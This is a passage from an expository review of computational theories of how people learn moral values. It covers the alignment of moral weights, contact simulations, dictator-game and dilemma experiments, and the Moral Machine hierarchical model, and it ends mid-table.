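### Fitting principles to feelings

External alignment takes an average, which cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If nobody in a village gives all people a weight above 0.05, a child there cannot exceed 0.05 by external alignment, no matter whom she cares about most. So external alignment can spread an unusual value that someone already holds, but it can't explain how a more impartial value first arose.

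Internal alignment is meant to fill this gap. It compares how much the learner actually values each person with how much her principles imply she should:

I(w) = −[(α(Ann) − V(w, Ann))² + (α(Ben) − V(w, Ben))² + …]

V(w, Ann) is the sum of the candidate weights that apply to Ann, and α(Ann) is the learner's current valuation of Ann, including any attachment. If the learner has no attachments, her current weights already fit her valuations perfectly and she has no reason to change them. Once she forms an attachment, she looks for the weights that best predict her valuations. This is a least-squares regression, with people as the data points and principles as the explanatory variables.

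Suppose a learner has an in-group weight of 0.35 and an all-people weight of 0.05, ignoring the other principles. She knows several members of her own group, whom she values at 0.40 each, and two outsiders, whom she values at 0.05 each. She then grows fond of one outsider, with an attachment of 0.4, and so values him at 0.45. The best-fitting all-people weight is now 0.25, the average of 0.45 and 0.05. The best-fitting in-group weight is 0.15, which keeps members of her own group at 0.40. Her concern for the second outsider has risen from 0.05 to 0.25, although she has no attachment to him.

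The effect is weaker when she knows more outsiders. With ten, the all-people weight would rise only to 0.09, because nine of them would still give her no reason to change. But the attachment keeps its full strength after the weights move, so the gap opens again. In the example with two outsiders, a second round would bring the in-group weight down to zero. The process stops because weights must stay positive and add up to one, and because external alignment pulls her back towards the people around her. How far a friendship changes someone's values therefore depends on both how strong it is and how often she reconsiders them.

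### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

A new attachment shifts different weights depending on who the new friend is. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner whose caregiver and whole society had narrow values, and gave her one additional attachment of strength 1. An attachment to someone in her own group moved weight from kin to in-group. An attachment to a cooperative outsider moved weight towards indirect reciprocity. When the outsider was also outside the cooperative community (a "sinner", as they call him), only the all-people principle covered him, so the weight on that principle rose sharply.

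They use this to contrast two kinds of moral change. In external alignment, someone who loves a saint can take on the saint's impartial values, as when a prejudiced white person comes to admire Martin Luther King. In internal alignment, someone loves a sinner, who has no impartial values to copy, but can still accommodate him by caring more about everyone. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a man escaping slavery, and may come to value other black people as a result.

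The contrast is less clear in the equations. Attachment to a sinner also raises his α in the external equation, so the learner will copy some of his values. The learner therefore cannot "love the sinner, hate the sin", which is a drawback of using one number for both affection and moral influence.

Huck is a doubtful example too. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) uses him to illustrate a conflict between sympathy and bad morality. On Bennett's reading, Huck's sympathy wins and he helps Jim, but he never revises the principles by which he judges this to be wrong. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues themselves cite Bennett when they discuss people who live with an inconsistency.

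### How fast a society changes

The team simulated how such attachments might affect a whole society. The simulation began with 20 people who mostly valued kin and in-group, with no moral exemplars for learners to copy. In each generation, a fixed share of learners formed one attachment to somebody other than their caregiver.

In the first set of simulations, learners formed these attachments at random, so about half were to outsiders. When 5% of learners (one person per generation) formed an attachment, little changed. At 15% (three people), the society shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25% (five people), impartial principles outweighed narrow ones within three generations.

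In the second set, learners were more likely to become attached to people they often met, who were mostly from their own group. Almost nothing happened at 5%. Even at 25%, impartial values took around ten generations to overtake narrow ones. There were as many new friendships as before, so the delay came from who became friends with whom.

Switching off internal alignment left little or no change at any of the three rates. This confirms that the simulated change depends on internal alignment, though the equations more or less guarantee that it does. A learner who befriends an outsider can still copy the outsider's weights, but the outsiders in this society also have narrow values, so copying them cannot move the averages far.

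External alignment still affects how fast values change. When a friendship broadens one learner's values, the next generation learns partly from her, and newer friendships add to the change. This may be why increasing new attachments from one per generation to five has such a large effect. But the exact thresholds are specific to a society of 20 people in two equal groups with similar values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether a minority's values would survive or be absorbed into the majority's.

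They also ask why attitudes towards women and gay people have changed faster in some countries than attitudes towards other races, religions and nationalities. They suggest that people may have to experience an inconsistency repeatedly before they revise their values, and that they have fewer such experiences when groups live apart. The contact simulations fit this explanation, since gay people are born into families of every kind while people of different religions often live apart. But the simulations used no data on these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. Novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* may provide some of the missing contact by making readers feel the same inconsistency repeatedly.

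### Does concern only ever widen?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then tried the reverse, starting with an impartial society and letting people form attachments mostly within their own families and groups. Values did not narrow at any of the three rates. They propose a "moral ratchet", in which new affection can widen people's concern but does not narrow it again.

This follows from the equations, in which a group member's value is the in-group weight plus the all-people weight. Moving 0.1 from the all-people weight to the in-group weight leaves that value unchanged and lowers the value of outsiders, so it doesn't help the learner accommodate her new friend. Someone who already cares about everyone can care especially about her own group without caring less about outsiders.

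But this covers only positive attachments within the group, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulations, hatred instead narrowed a learner's moral concern. They started with a society in which everyone, including the learner, had impartial values, then gave the learner an attachment of −1 to one person. When she hated a member of her own group, her concern narrowed to kin and direct reciprocity. Hating a cooperative outsider shifted weight from people in general to her in-group, and hating a sinner reduced only her concern for people in general.

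The earlier example also works in reverse. Suppose the learner values everyone at 0.40, all of it from the all-people weight, and one of the two outsiders then robs her. An attachment of −0.40 brings the robber's value to zero. The best-fitting all-people weight drops to 0.20, and the in-group weight rises from zero to 0.20. The second outsider's value therefore falls by half, although he had no part in the robbery.

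Under external alignment, hatred can also push the average outside the range of existing values, because a negative α, taken literally, rewards the learner for being unlike the person she hates. Suppose her caregiver has an α of 1 and an in-group weight of 0.3, and an enemy has an α of −0.4 and an in-group weight of 0.1. The learner's own in-group weight then becomes 0.43, higher than either of theirs. A demagogue could also undo impartial values just by attracting enough followers.

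The theory as a whole has no general bias towards wider concern, so "ratchet" is too strong a word for it. Concern widened in the society-wide simulations because every new attachment in them was positive. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated hatred in individual learners but not across generations. A better test would give each generation both friendships and hatreds, and measure how many friendships it takes to offset one hatred.

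### Other ways out of an inconsistency

In these simulations, a learner whose feelings conflict with her principles can only change the principles' weights. People can respond in other ways. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a father who is hostile to gay people and learns that his own child is gay. He might come to care more about people in general, but he might instead redraw the boundary of his group to include his child while still excluding other gay people, or come to love his child less. Either of the last two changes would remove the conflict without benefiting anyone else.

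He might also do nothing. He may not notice the conflict, or may ignore it because facing it would damage his self-image. Or he may believe there is no conflict, because he thinks that people he loves can rightly have a lower standing than others. Many husbands who loved their wives have believed that women should have fewer rights. A model that included all these responses would presumably predict slower change than the simulations did. How much slower would depend on how often people choose each response, which the theory doesn't specify.

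The idea behind internal alignment comes partly from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, who call it *moral consistency reasoning*. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells their main example. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter, collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother thought they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would kill the family and others if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. She could not accept that family handing Marius over, and she could find no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, so the family decided to protect Jan.

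Campbell and Kumar call her two responses practically inconsistent, because they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The responses don't contradict each other logically, since they are about different people. A person who notices such a conflict can revise the judgment she is less sure of, or look for a relevant difference between the cases and test it on a new one. Peter Singer's argument about famine works this way. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes, but not that they must give up luxuries to save a starving child far away. If someone answers that other people could help the starving child, Singer imagines idle bystanders around the pond and asks whether there is still a duty to save the drowning child.

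Internal alignment leaves out this search for a relevant difference. Its six principles fix in advance which differences can matter, and the feelings are never revised. Prejudice can also enter through the search, since a person who wants to find a difference often will. Paulo notes that the mother's change of mind probably depended on seeing Jan as a fellow Norwegian, and that the reasoning might have failed if he had not seemed like "one of us". One can then ask whether it is right to exclude him, but answering that takes another round of the same reasoning.

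Paulo objects that consistency reasoning stops once a person has reconciled two cases, without producing a general rule for new ones. Internal alignment goes further in this respect because it changes the weight on a principle, which immediately affects how the learner treats people it has never met. Neither method helps with a choice between two things that a person rightly values. Paulo's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. He could still be torn even if his feelings and principles agreed perfectly.

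Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also compare internal alignment to *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that most versions of the method begin by filtering the judgments. Rawls set aside judgments people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain or lose. Internal alignment has no such filter, so a robbery victim's hatred counts as fully as a considered conviction. But the father is upset and has a great deal at stake, so Rawls's filter might also exclude his feelings about his gay child, which would have broadened his values.

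It is much less certain whether reasoning of this kind has changed societies. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined the evidence that Campbell and Kumar offer, which includes experiments where the order of two trolley dilemmas affects people's answers. In one, people who first read about pushing a man to his death to save five others rated a second case, in which someone diverts a threat instead, about half a point differently on a seven-point scale. This effect is small and has other plausible explanations. Small changes could add up, but only if people reason this way often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden found no studies that followed people long enough to tell.

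People who have more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but they may seek out that contact because their attitudes have already softened. In the simulated society, attachments form through chance or proximity, and values change afterwards. Among real people, values could change first and friendships follow. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same people's friendships and moral weights repeatedly and see which changed first.

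## Do people learn values in the way the models say?

Experiments can show whether real people learn as the 2017 theory describes, which its simulations could not. They give fairly good evidence that people infer one another's values roughly as the models describe. There is less evidence about how people's own values change, and much of it is about learning from consequences rather than from other people's values.

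### Predicting a stranger's choices

Stanley and colleagues tested the inference with the dictator game, in which one player chooses between two splits of payoffs and the other has no say. They programmed four characters with fixed preferences. One maximised the total payoff, one its own payoff, one its lead over the other player, and one tried to lose. For each character, 83 people watched some choices and predicted others, without learning whether their predictions were right.

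Participants usually had to combine several choices to work out what a character valued, because different characters often made the same choice. If an option paid the chooser 4 more and the other player 2 more, every character took it except the one that was trying to lose. If an option paid the chooser 2 more and the other player 4 less, both the selfish character and the competitive one took it.

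Stanley and colleagues then compared models of how participants made their predictions. They penalized each model whenever a participant made a prediction to which the model had assigned a low probability.

| Model | How it assumes people predict | Penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Bayesian | They revise graded beliefs about how much a character values each player's payoff | 5,811 |
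| Best model with a few types | They revise the odds that a character belongs to each of a few types | about 8,470 |
| No learning | They stick to their first expectations | 10,684 |
| No memory | They go by the latest choice alone | 12,058 |
| Guessing | They answer at random | 13,272 |

The models with types test the common intuition that we sort people into kinds. Stanley and colleagues tried over 15,000 sets of types, including every way of picking three or four points from a five-by-five grid of weights. None did nearly as well as the continuous model, presumably because a handful of types can't represent somebody who is slightly generous. A model with only good and evil people did worse than guessing (14,640), but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers fixed its starting beliefs instead of fitting them to the participants.

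These results support the 2017 theory's claims that people treat other people's values as a matter of degree and that they combine old impressions with new evidence. As Stanley and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that people use Bayes' rule specifically, because other procedures also combine the two. The comparison covered only two weights, one for each player's payoff. None of the characters had relatives or belonged to a group, so the experiment did not test the hierarchical part of the theory.

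A second experiment found that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. In it, 73 students played each other, switching between choosing and predicting, with eight seconds for each decision. In the 2017 function, a person with a self weight of 0.5 would have this ratio if their α for strangers were about 0.11. The invented family-first weights used earlier imply a ratio of 20 to 1, and the impartial ones 2.5 to 1. I wouldn't read much into the exact nine-to-one figure, because the players were students playing for small payoffs under time pressure.

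Some of the students' choices fit the 2017 function badly. Their sensitivity to the other player's payoff grew faster than the payoff itself, so a gain of 4 counted for more than twice as much as a gain of 2. In the 2017 function it counts for exactly twice as much. The function could still fit these choices if each extra point added more to a stranger's welfare than the last, but people usually assume the opposite about money. Antisocial preferences were also more common than in earlier estimates. The function's six weights cannot be negative, so it can represent spite towards a stranger only as a negative attachment to someone the chooser hardly knows.

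The students' starting beliefs were partly wrong too. They correctly expected other players to care mostly about themselves, but they also expected them to mind being behind more than being ahead. The choosers' decisions showed that they minded being ahead more.

### Working backwards from praise and blame

People can also learn from what others say about a third person. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a group of three students gets a failing grade, and Andrew blames George more than he blames Amanda. Most of us would conclude that George didn't try very hard, because we reason backwards from the blame to the behaviour that would have earned it.

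Davis and colleagues found that people systematically draw inferences from praise and blame. In one experiment, participants read short stories and used praise and blame to judge a person's effort, ability and social role. In another, they inferred which path someone had taken to the office from how much a coworker praised that person for picking up a coffee. In a third, they worked out what had happened from how much blame each of several agents received. Models that used Bayes' rule to infer the causes of praise and blame predicted participants' answers accurately.

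These participants could assume that laziness deserves blame and infer what happened, whereas the 2017 learner knows what happened and has to infer what people value. A child listening to her parents discuss a neighbour may know neither what happened nor what her parents value. The study of punishment by Radkani and colleagues comes closer to the child's situation, because its 1,254 participants had to judge the act and the punisher's motives together. A Bayesian model captured those judgments too. In both studies, the good fit shows that people reach answers like the model's, but Davis and colleagues note that their participants may have used simpler shortcuts.

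### Learning from a bad result

Inferring values is only half of the theory. To test the other half, researchers have to change people's own choices, and many have done so by varying the outcomes of those choices. Much of this work relies on a distinction between two ways of learning from outcomes.

*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. A friend asks what you think of her party outfit, and you tell her it is out of style. Before she can respond, she reads an unpleasant text message, and when she looks up she is upset. The next day, your spouse asks how you like the dinner.

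*Model-free learning* means learning which actions have paid off. A model-free learner remembers only that honesty ended badly, and is less honest about the dinner. The standard calculation moves the value of an action part of the way towards its latest result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

In an invented example, if honesty starts with a value of 0.6, the bad result counts as 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of honesty falls to 0.3. The calculation doesn't include the text message. *Model-based learning* means learning what actions lead to and choosing between them by their expected outcomes. A model-based learner works out that the message probably upset the friend, and stays as honest about the dinner as before. This takes more effort, but it avoids learning the wrong lesson.

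The distinction matters for morality because a model-free learner ends up with feelings about acts themselves. Many people find it distressing to fire a fake gun at someone, even though they know nobody can get hurt. A learned aversion like this could be the source of the penalty for forbidden acts, which the 2017 theory includes but does not explain.

To separate the two kinds of learning, Tahmasebi and colleagues had 130 people face the same dilemma 125 times. A runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens is approaching a junction. If it goes left, it may contaminate a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them. If it goes right, down a closed track, it may kill a colleague. The participant chooses a direction, but a computer sends the wagon the other way 30% of the time. Either track can turn out to be harmless, and the probability of this changes gradually.

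Suppose you order the wagon to the right, the computer sends it left by mistake, and nobody is hurt. If you learn in a model-free way, you will order it to the right again, since that order preceded a good result. If you learn in a model-based way, you will order it to the left next time, since the left track now looks safe.

When the computer had obeyed, participants repeated their order 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. When the computer had made a mistake, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. Purely model-free learners would show the same gap in both situations, and purely model-based learners would reverse it after a mistake. In a mixture of the two, the effects would roughly cancel after a mistake, as they did here. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that people learn in both ways. But participants repeated their previous order almost nine times in ten whatever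 the result, so learning had little effect compared with the preferences they had already settled on.

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) used a similar task with real electric shocks. Their 36 participants chose between pictures to avoid shocks, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to a stranger. On a scale from 0 (fully model-free) to 1 (fully model-based), they averaged 0.55 when choosing for themselves and 0.45 for the stranger. They were especially likely to change their choice after the stranger received a shock, even when the shock resulted from bad luck in the task.

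The study is small, and the difference is modest. It also doesn't show people acquiring a concern for strangers. The participants apparently already didn't want to hurt the stranger, and were learning which pictures to avoid.

*Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan* (Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher, 2025) reviews evidence that people rely less on model-based learning in childhood and old age than in between. That could be a problem for the 2017 theory, in which a young learner needs a model of how other people's values produce their choices. But planning through a two-step game is a different skill from understanding a parent. The same review cites work in which five- and six-year-olds could already infer other people's abilities and preferences from costs and benefits.

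### Thirteen dilemmas and their endings

The experiments by Maier and colleagues come closer to showing a change in values. Over 13 dilemmas, participants came to favour either following moral rules or weighing costs and benefits, depending on which had ended well. Across four experiments with 2,328 participants, the researchers also examined what people had learned and whether it carried over to anything else.

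Someone who breaks a rule by acting, and sees it end well, might conclude that weighing costs and benefits works well, or just that acting does. The dilemmas can distinguish these two lessons because the rule required acting in some and holding back in others. When weighing costs and benefits had worked well, models in which people learn about the strategy were the best fit for 86% to 93% of participants, depending on the experiment. When following rules had worked well, these models were the best fit for only 28% to 42%, and most of the other participants seemed to have learned whether to act. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many different rules. Learning that telling the truth turns out well, for example, is little help in a dilemma about killing.

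What participants learned carried over to other questions. On a scale that measures willingness to harm some people to help more, participants for whom cost–benefit choices had ended well scored about half a standard deviation higher than those for whom following rules had ended well. In one experiment, participants also divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development and one that supports conventional research. Those for whom cost–benefit choices had ended well gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73.

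The effect on donations was less reliable. In a larger experiment, it was clear only among people who seemed to have learned about strategies. The last experiment tested only such people, about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. Their answers and donations still showed the effect, so it is unlikely to come from a wish to please the experimenters. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts for weeks.

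But these people's values may not have changed. In the 2017 theory, a choice depends both on the chooser's weights and on what she expects to happen. If 13 stories convince her that breaking rules usually ends well, she will break more rules even if her weights stay the same. The second experiment provides some evidence for this reading, because participants' predictions about new dilemmas changed but their feelings about harmless versions of harmful acts, such as shooting a prop gun, did not. The shift on the scale is harder to explain this way, though somebody who expects sacrifices to work may also be more willing to approve of them. The experiments were not designed to tell whether the 2017 function's penalty for forbidden acts fell or the expected benefits rose.

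### Feedback from other people

Consequences can therefore change moral choices without any lesson from another person. What happens when other people do provide the feedback?

In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants imagined that kidnappers would let them save one of two groups of hostages. Each group appeared as small figures inside the spots of a die. The groups were equally large, but one was packed into fewer spots. After each choice, participants received feedback on whether it was correct. The correct answer was always the die with fewer spots for some participants and the die with more spots for others.

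These rules make no moral sense, but people learned them easily. Those rewarded for choosing fewer spots did so 94% of the time over 30 rounds, and kept doing so when the feedback stopped. In the final rounds of a further experiment, 240 people chose whether to save a larger or a smaller group. When the larger group had fewer spots, people who had received no feedback saved it 89% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had learned to choose more spots.

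The article emphasises that people abandon a learned rule when following it would save fewer people, and participants did so in most of their choices. But the arbitrary feedback also tripled the share of choices that saved fewer people, from 11% to 34%, a large effect for 30 messages on a screen. Participants may have thought they were learning the rules of a game, though, and nobody asked whether they believed the rule was morally right. According to the 2017 theory, correction from a source that the learner doesn't care about should not change her weights. So either these participants complied without changing their values, or people learn from a wider range of sources than the theory allows.

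Other people's opinions can also affect moral judgments when nobody is being corrected. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they are at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their own confidence. Most then saw how many forum users agreed with them, how certain each side was, or both, but nobody saw any arguments. All participants then answered again.

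Among participants who saw only how opinion was divided, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident. In a control group that saw no opinions, 5.3% did. Seeing opinions also made people more confident. Confidence rose in 25.9% of the cases where it could, compared with 8.6% in the control group. When participants saw both how opinion was divided and how certain each side was, their judgments were less likely to weaken if their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect.

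This resembles external alignment, but a simpler explanation is that participants who saw that most readers disagreed with them may have suspected they had misread the story, and corrected their verdict without changing their values. The forum users were also strangers, and participants gave their second answer right after seeing the opinions. The experiment therefore shows that a bare count of opinions can change a judgment about one case, but not whether people would treat the next case differently.

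Approval can influence people over longer periods. Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and ran two experiments with 240 people in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Users became more likely to express outrage again after receiving approval for it. They also adjusted to what was normal in their network. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to approval, perhaps because they already knew what others expected.

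Here too, it is hard to tell whether values changed. A user who posts angrier messages may have come to care more about the issue, or may only have learned what gets attention. The review *Learning from other minds* objects more generally to models that treat information from other people as a cue to reward. People can draw flexible conclusions from a single observation because they have ideas about the minds behind the behaviour. Counting likes and posts reveals little about those ideas, so to find out what a user learned, researchers would have to ask what she thinks the approval meant or see what she does when she has no audience.

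### Weights that follow results

In the 2017 theory, a person's moral weights come from the people she cares about. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people instead learn them from the outcomes of their decisions. In their model, an agent has a separate weight for the welfare of each party affected by a decision. The weight on a party rises when taking its welfare into account leads to a better outcome than the agent expected, and falls when the outcome is worse than expected.

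A simplified version of the rule, with invented numbers, shows how this might work. A farmer gives strangers a weight of 0.2 and expects a gain of 4 from dealing fairly with one. The stranger comes back with more business, and the gain turns out to be 6. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.05 × (6 − 4) = 0.3. If the stranger had cheated her and she had gained nothing, the weight would have fallen to zero. The weight can change this way without anyone setting an example, and without her caring about anyone who already values strangers.

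Spiteri and colleagues use this idea to explain why people in societies with more trade tend to treat strangers better. In *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, they simulated agents in markets, where agents gain by cooperating with strangers, and in settings where they gain by exploiting them. The simulations reproduced two patterns from real data. Small-scale societies differ in how much people give away in the dictator game, and 188 Italian municipalities differ in how many letters come back in lost-letter experiments, in which researchers leave addressed letters in public places.

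This shows that learning from results could produce these patterns, but other processes could too. People who already trust strangers may be quicker to trade with them. Or a few generations of traders may have come to value strangers for some other reason, and their children may have copied them, as external alignment would predict. The data compare places rather than following individuals as their weights change.

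The two theories make different predictions. Suppose dealing fairly with strangers stops paying, but everyone the farmer loves still believes in it. Her concern for strangers should decline if her weights follow results, but persist if they follow the values of the people she loves. The theories also differ in how far a lesson spreads. Separate weights for each party, unlike general principles, don't tell the farmer how to treat a kind of person she has never dealt with. If "strangers" counts as a single party, the lesson spreads to all of them, but we then need an explanation of how she came to group people that way.

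UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Lieder, describes evidence that moral learning depends on whether people pay attention to how their past actions affected distant others. If so, someone could harm people far away for years without learning from it. She could still learn through external alignment if somebody she cares about noticed the harm.

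### Testing alignment directly

None of these experiments tests external alignment directly. Its distinctive claim is that people move further towards the values of those they care about more. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary how much the learner cares about someone, and measure the learner's own weights before and after she finds out what that person values.

The Ultimatum Game study by Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues came closest, since some participants partly adopted a preference they had inferred from a Teacher. But the study compared Teachers with different preferences, so it can't show whether participants would have learned more from a Teacher they were fond of. The preference they adopted was also a dislike of getting more than others, which the 2017 function has no term for. Magid and Schulz studied caring relationships but did not measure moral weights.

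Internal alignment has even less support from these experiments. None of them led participants to become attached to someone new and then checked whether they treated other members of that person's group better. The dictator game would be a reasonable test. Participants could divide payoffs with two outsiders they had never met, spend time getting to know one of them, and then divide payoffs with both again. Any theory could explain more generosity towards the new friend, but internal alignment also predicts more generosity towards the other outsider, whom they still don't know. If weights follow results, generosity towards that second outsider should increase only when generosity towards outsiders has turned out better than expected.

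## Can a person's moral weights be recovered from a few dilemmas?

Predicting a player's choices in the dictator game requires two weights, one for each player's payoff. Kim and colleagues try to estimate 18 weights for each person from as few as eight answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Eight either-or answers can't determine 18 numbers by themselves, so their 2018 model assumes that the members of a group have related values and uses everyone's answers to help estimate each person's weights.

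### The Moral Machine

The answers come from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. In each dilemma, a visitor chooses whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group of up to five characters, or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The 20 characters include children, elderly people, athletes, doctors, executives, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of one completely random dilemma and two dilemmas on each of six themes: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. In a gender dilemma, for example, every man on one side has a female counterpart on the other. The program also varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether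 the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas even without the random ones, so a model can't succeed by memorising answers.

The answers have some obvious weaknesses as evidence about moral values. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and those who filled in a survey were mostly men, typically in their twenties and thirties. The website presents every death as certain, and nobody has to choose between a relative and a stranger. Visitors also give up nothing by choosing, unlike the father who spent a Saturday carrying his cousin's furniture, so their answers are more like stated opinions about what cars should do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also raises the problem that people may choose out of personal desire or prejudice. If they do, we could model their preferences perfectly and still learn little about what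 they would defend as right.

### From characters to a probability

The model represents each outcome with 24 numbers. Twenty count the survivors of each kind, and four describe their situation, such as how many were crossing on a red light. Kim and colleagues convert these numbers into 18 more abstract features, which serve as the model's moral principles. For example, an elderly man counts toward both *old* and *male*.

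Each respondent has a weight for each feature, which can be positive or negative. To get the utility u of an outcome, the model multiplies each weight by the number of survivors who have that feature and adds up the results. The chance that the respondent chooses to swerve depends on the difference between the two utilities:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = u(swerve) − u(stay)

This logistic function is the softmax choice rule for two options.

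Kim and colleagues give an example dilemma in which two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing on red in front of a car. The car can either stay on course and kill them or swerve and kill its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The table uses invented weights.

| Feature | Saved by swerving | Saved by staying | Weight | Effect on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
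| Young | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Crossing on red | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Male | 2 | 2 | any | 0 |
| Female | 1 | 1 | any | 0 |

The effects add up to −2.1, so this respondent chooses to swerve with probability 1 / (1 + e^2.1), or about 11%.

A negative weight on *old* lowers elderly people's value relative to other people's, but it doesn't mean that the respondent wants them to die. The value of a life itself has to come from features that everybody shares. Suppose *male* and *female* both have a weight of 1. They cancel out in the original dilemma, because each group has two males and one female. But if the boy were alone in the car, saving the three pedestrians would be worth 3 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) = 1.5 and saving him would be worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The respondent would then swerve 47.5% of the time. The weights therefore imply how many old people who ignored the light are worth one child,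 a number few respondents could state if asked. Moral judgments may not add up like this, and *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) looks for a better model of the same website's data that includes duties as well as consequences.

### What a single answer leaves open

If a respondent lets the car stay on course in the original dilemma, we learn little about the reason. Here are three invented respondents who would all swerve 11% of the time:

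| Respondent | Weights (all others zero) | Chance of swerving, pedestrians on red | Chance of swerving, no traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers age and the law | old −0.3, young 0.6, red −0.2 | 11% | 18% |
| Considers only the law | red −0.7 | 11% | 50% |
| Protects passengers | passenger 0.7 | 11% | 11% |

Suppose a learner starts by giving each description equal probability. Seeing the respondent keep the car on course doesn't change these probabilities, because that choice has an 89% probability under all three descriptions. If the respondent then swerves in the same dilemma without a traffic light, the probability that they consider only the law rises to 63%. The probability of the first description falls to 23%, and that of the third to 14%.

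The Moral Machine provides contrasts like this one by mixing its themes and situations, but each respondent sees only a few of them. If the 13 dilemmas come in random order, about one respondent in eight sees neither of the two gender dilemmas in the first eight. The model then has to estimate that person's weights on *male* and *female* from dilemmas about something else.

Doubling all of the first respondent's weights would lower the chance of swerving in the original dilemma from 11% to 1.5%, and halving them would raise it to 26%. A respondent with small weights may have mild preferences, or may have strong ones and click carelessly, and a better choice of dilemmas wouldn't show which. The 2017 theory distinguished these possibilities by making the weights add up to one and setting the sensitivity separately. The 2018 model has no separate sensitivity, so its weights reflect both. The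 ratios between them are still meaningful, because carelessness shrinks all the weights together.

### Learning from the rest of the group

Kim and colleagues assume that each respondent's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group norm:

w(person) ~ Normal(w(group), Σ)

Here w(group) is the list of 18 average weights, and Σ (sigma) records how much group members' weights vary on each feature and how the weights are correlated. For example, someone who puts a high value on babies probably also puts a high value on pregnant women. Suppose these two weights vary equally within the group and have a correlation of 0.8. If a respondent's weight on babies is 1 above the average, the best guess for their weight on pregnancy is 0.8 above the average, even if none of their dilemmas included a pregnant woman. The learner that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated couldn't make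 this inference, because it treated the weights as unrelated.

The 2018 model estimates the individual weights, the norm and Σ together, looking for combinations in which the individual weights make the observed answers likely and are likely given the group. Before using any answers, it assumes that the average weights are around zero and that correlations are more likely to be weak than strong. These assumptions strongly affect the estimates in small samples, because Σ contains 18 variances and 153 correlations, while four respondents who answer eight dilemmas each provide only 32 answers.

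Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark, 13 answers each. They estimated the norm for the whole sample and the weights of each respondent, and picked out three people to show how much individuals vary around the norm. This illustrates the model's results but doesn't test their accuracy, because nobody knows the respondents' true weights. The respondents were also visitors to a website, who may not share the values of other Danes.

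### How much of the 2017 theory is left

The 2018 model keeps the weights and the hierarchy but drops the recursive utility that represented concern for what other people care about. If the man and woman in the car were the boy's parents, they might much prefer that he survive, but their wishes would not affect the utility the model assigns to saving him.

The principles also differ in kind, since those in the 2017 theory are relationships between the chooser and someone else, such as being kin, while those in the 2018 model are features of the people at risk, who have no connection to the respondent. Even knowing someone's 18 weights exactly wouldn't help predict whether that person would carry a cousin's furniture.

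Finally, the 2018 learner has no values of its own. It has no attachments and does not adjust its weights to match anyone else's, so the model involves neither external nor internal alignment. A successful test would therefore support only the claim that a learner can infer other people's values from limited evidence.

### Predicting five answers from eight

For their main test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 visitors who had completed at least one session and kept each visitor's first 13 answers. The website shows visitors a summary of their choices after 13 dilemmas, so the summary could not have influenced these answers. They took samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 visitors, fitted the model to the first eight answers from each person in a sample, and used it to predict the other five.

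They compared it with three simpler models, which they call benchmarks:

| Model | What the weights apply to | Whose weights | Do other people's answers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
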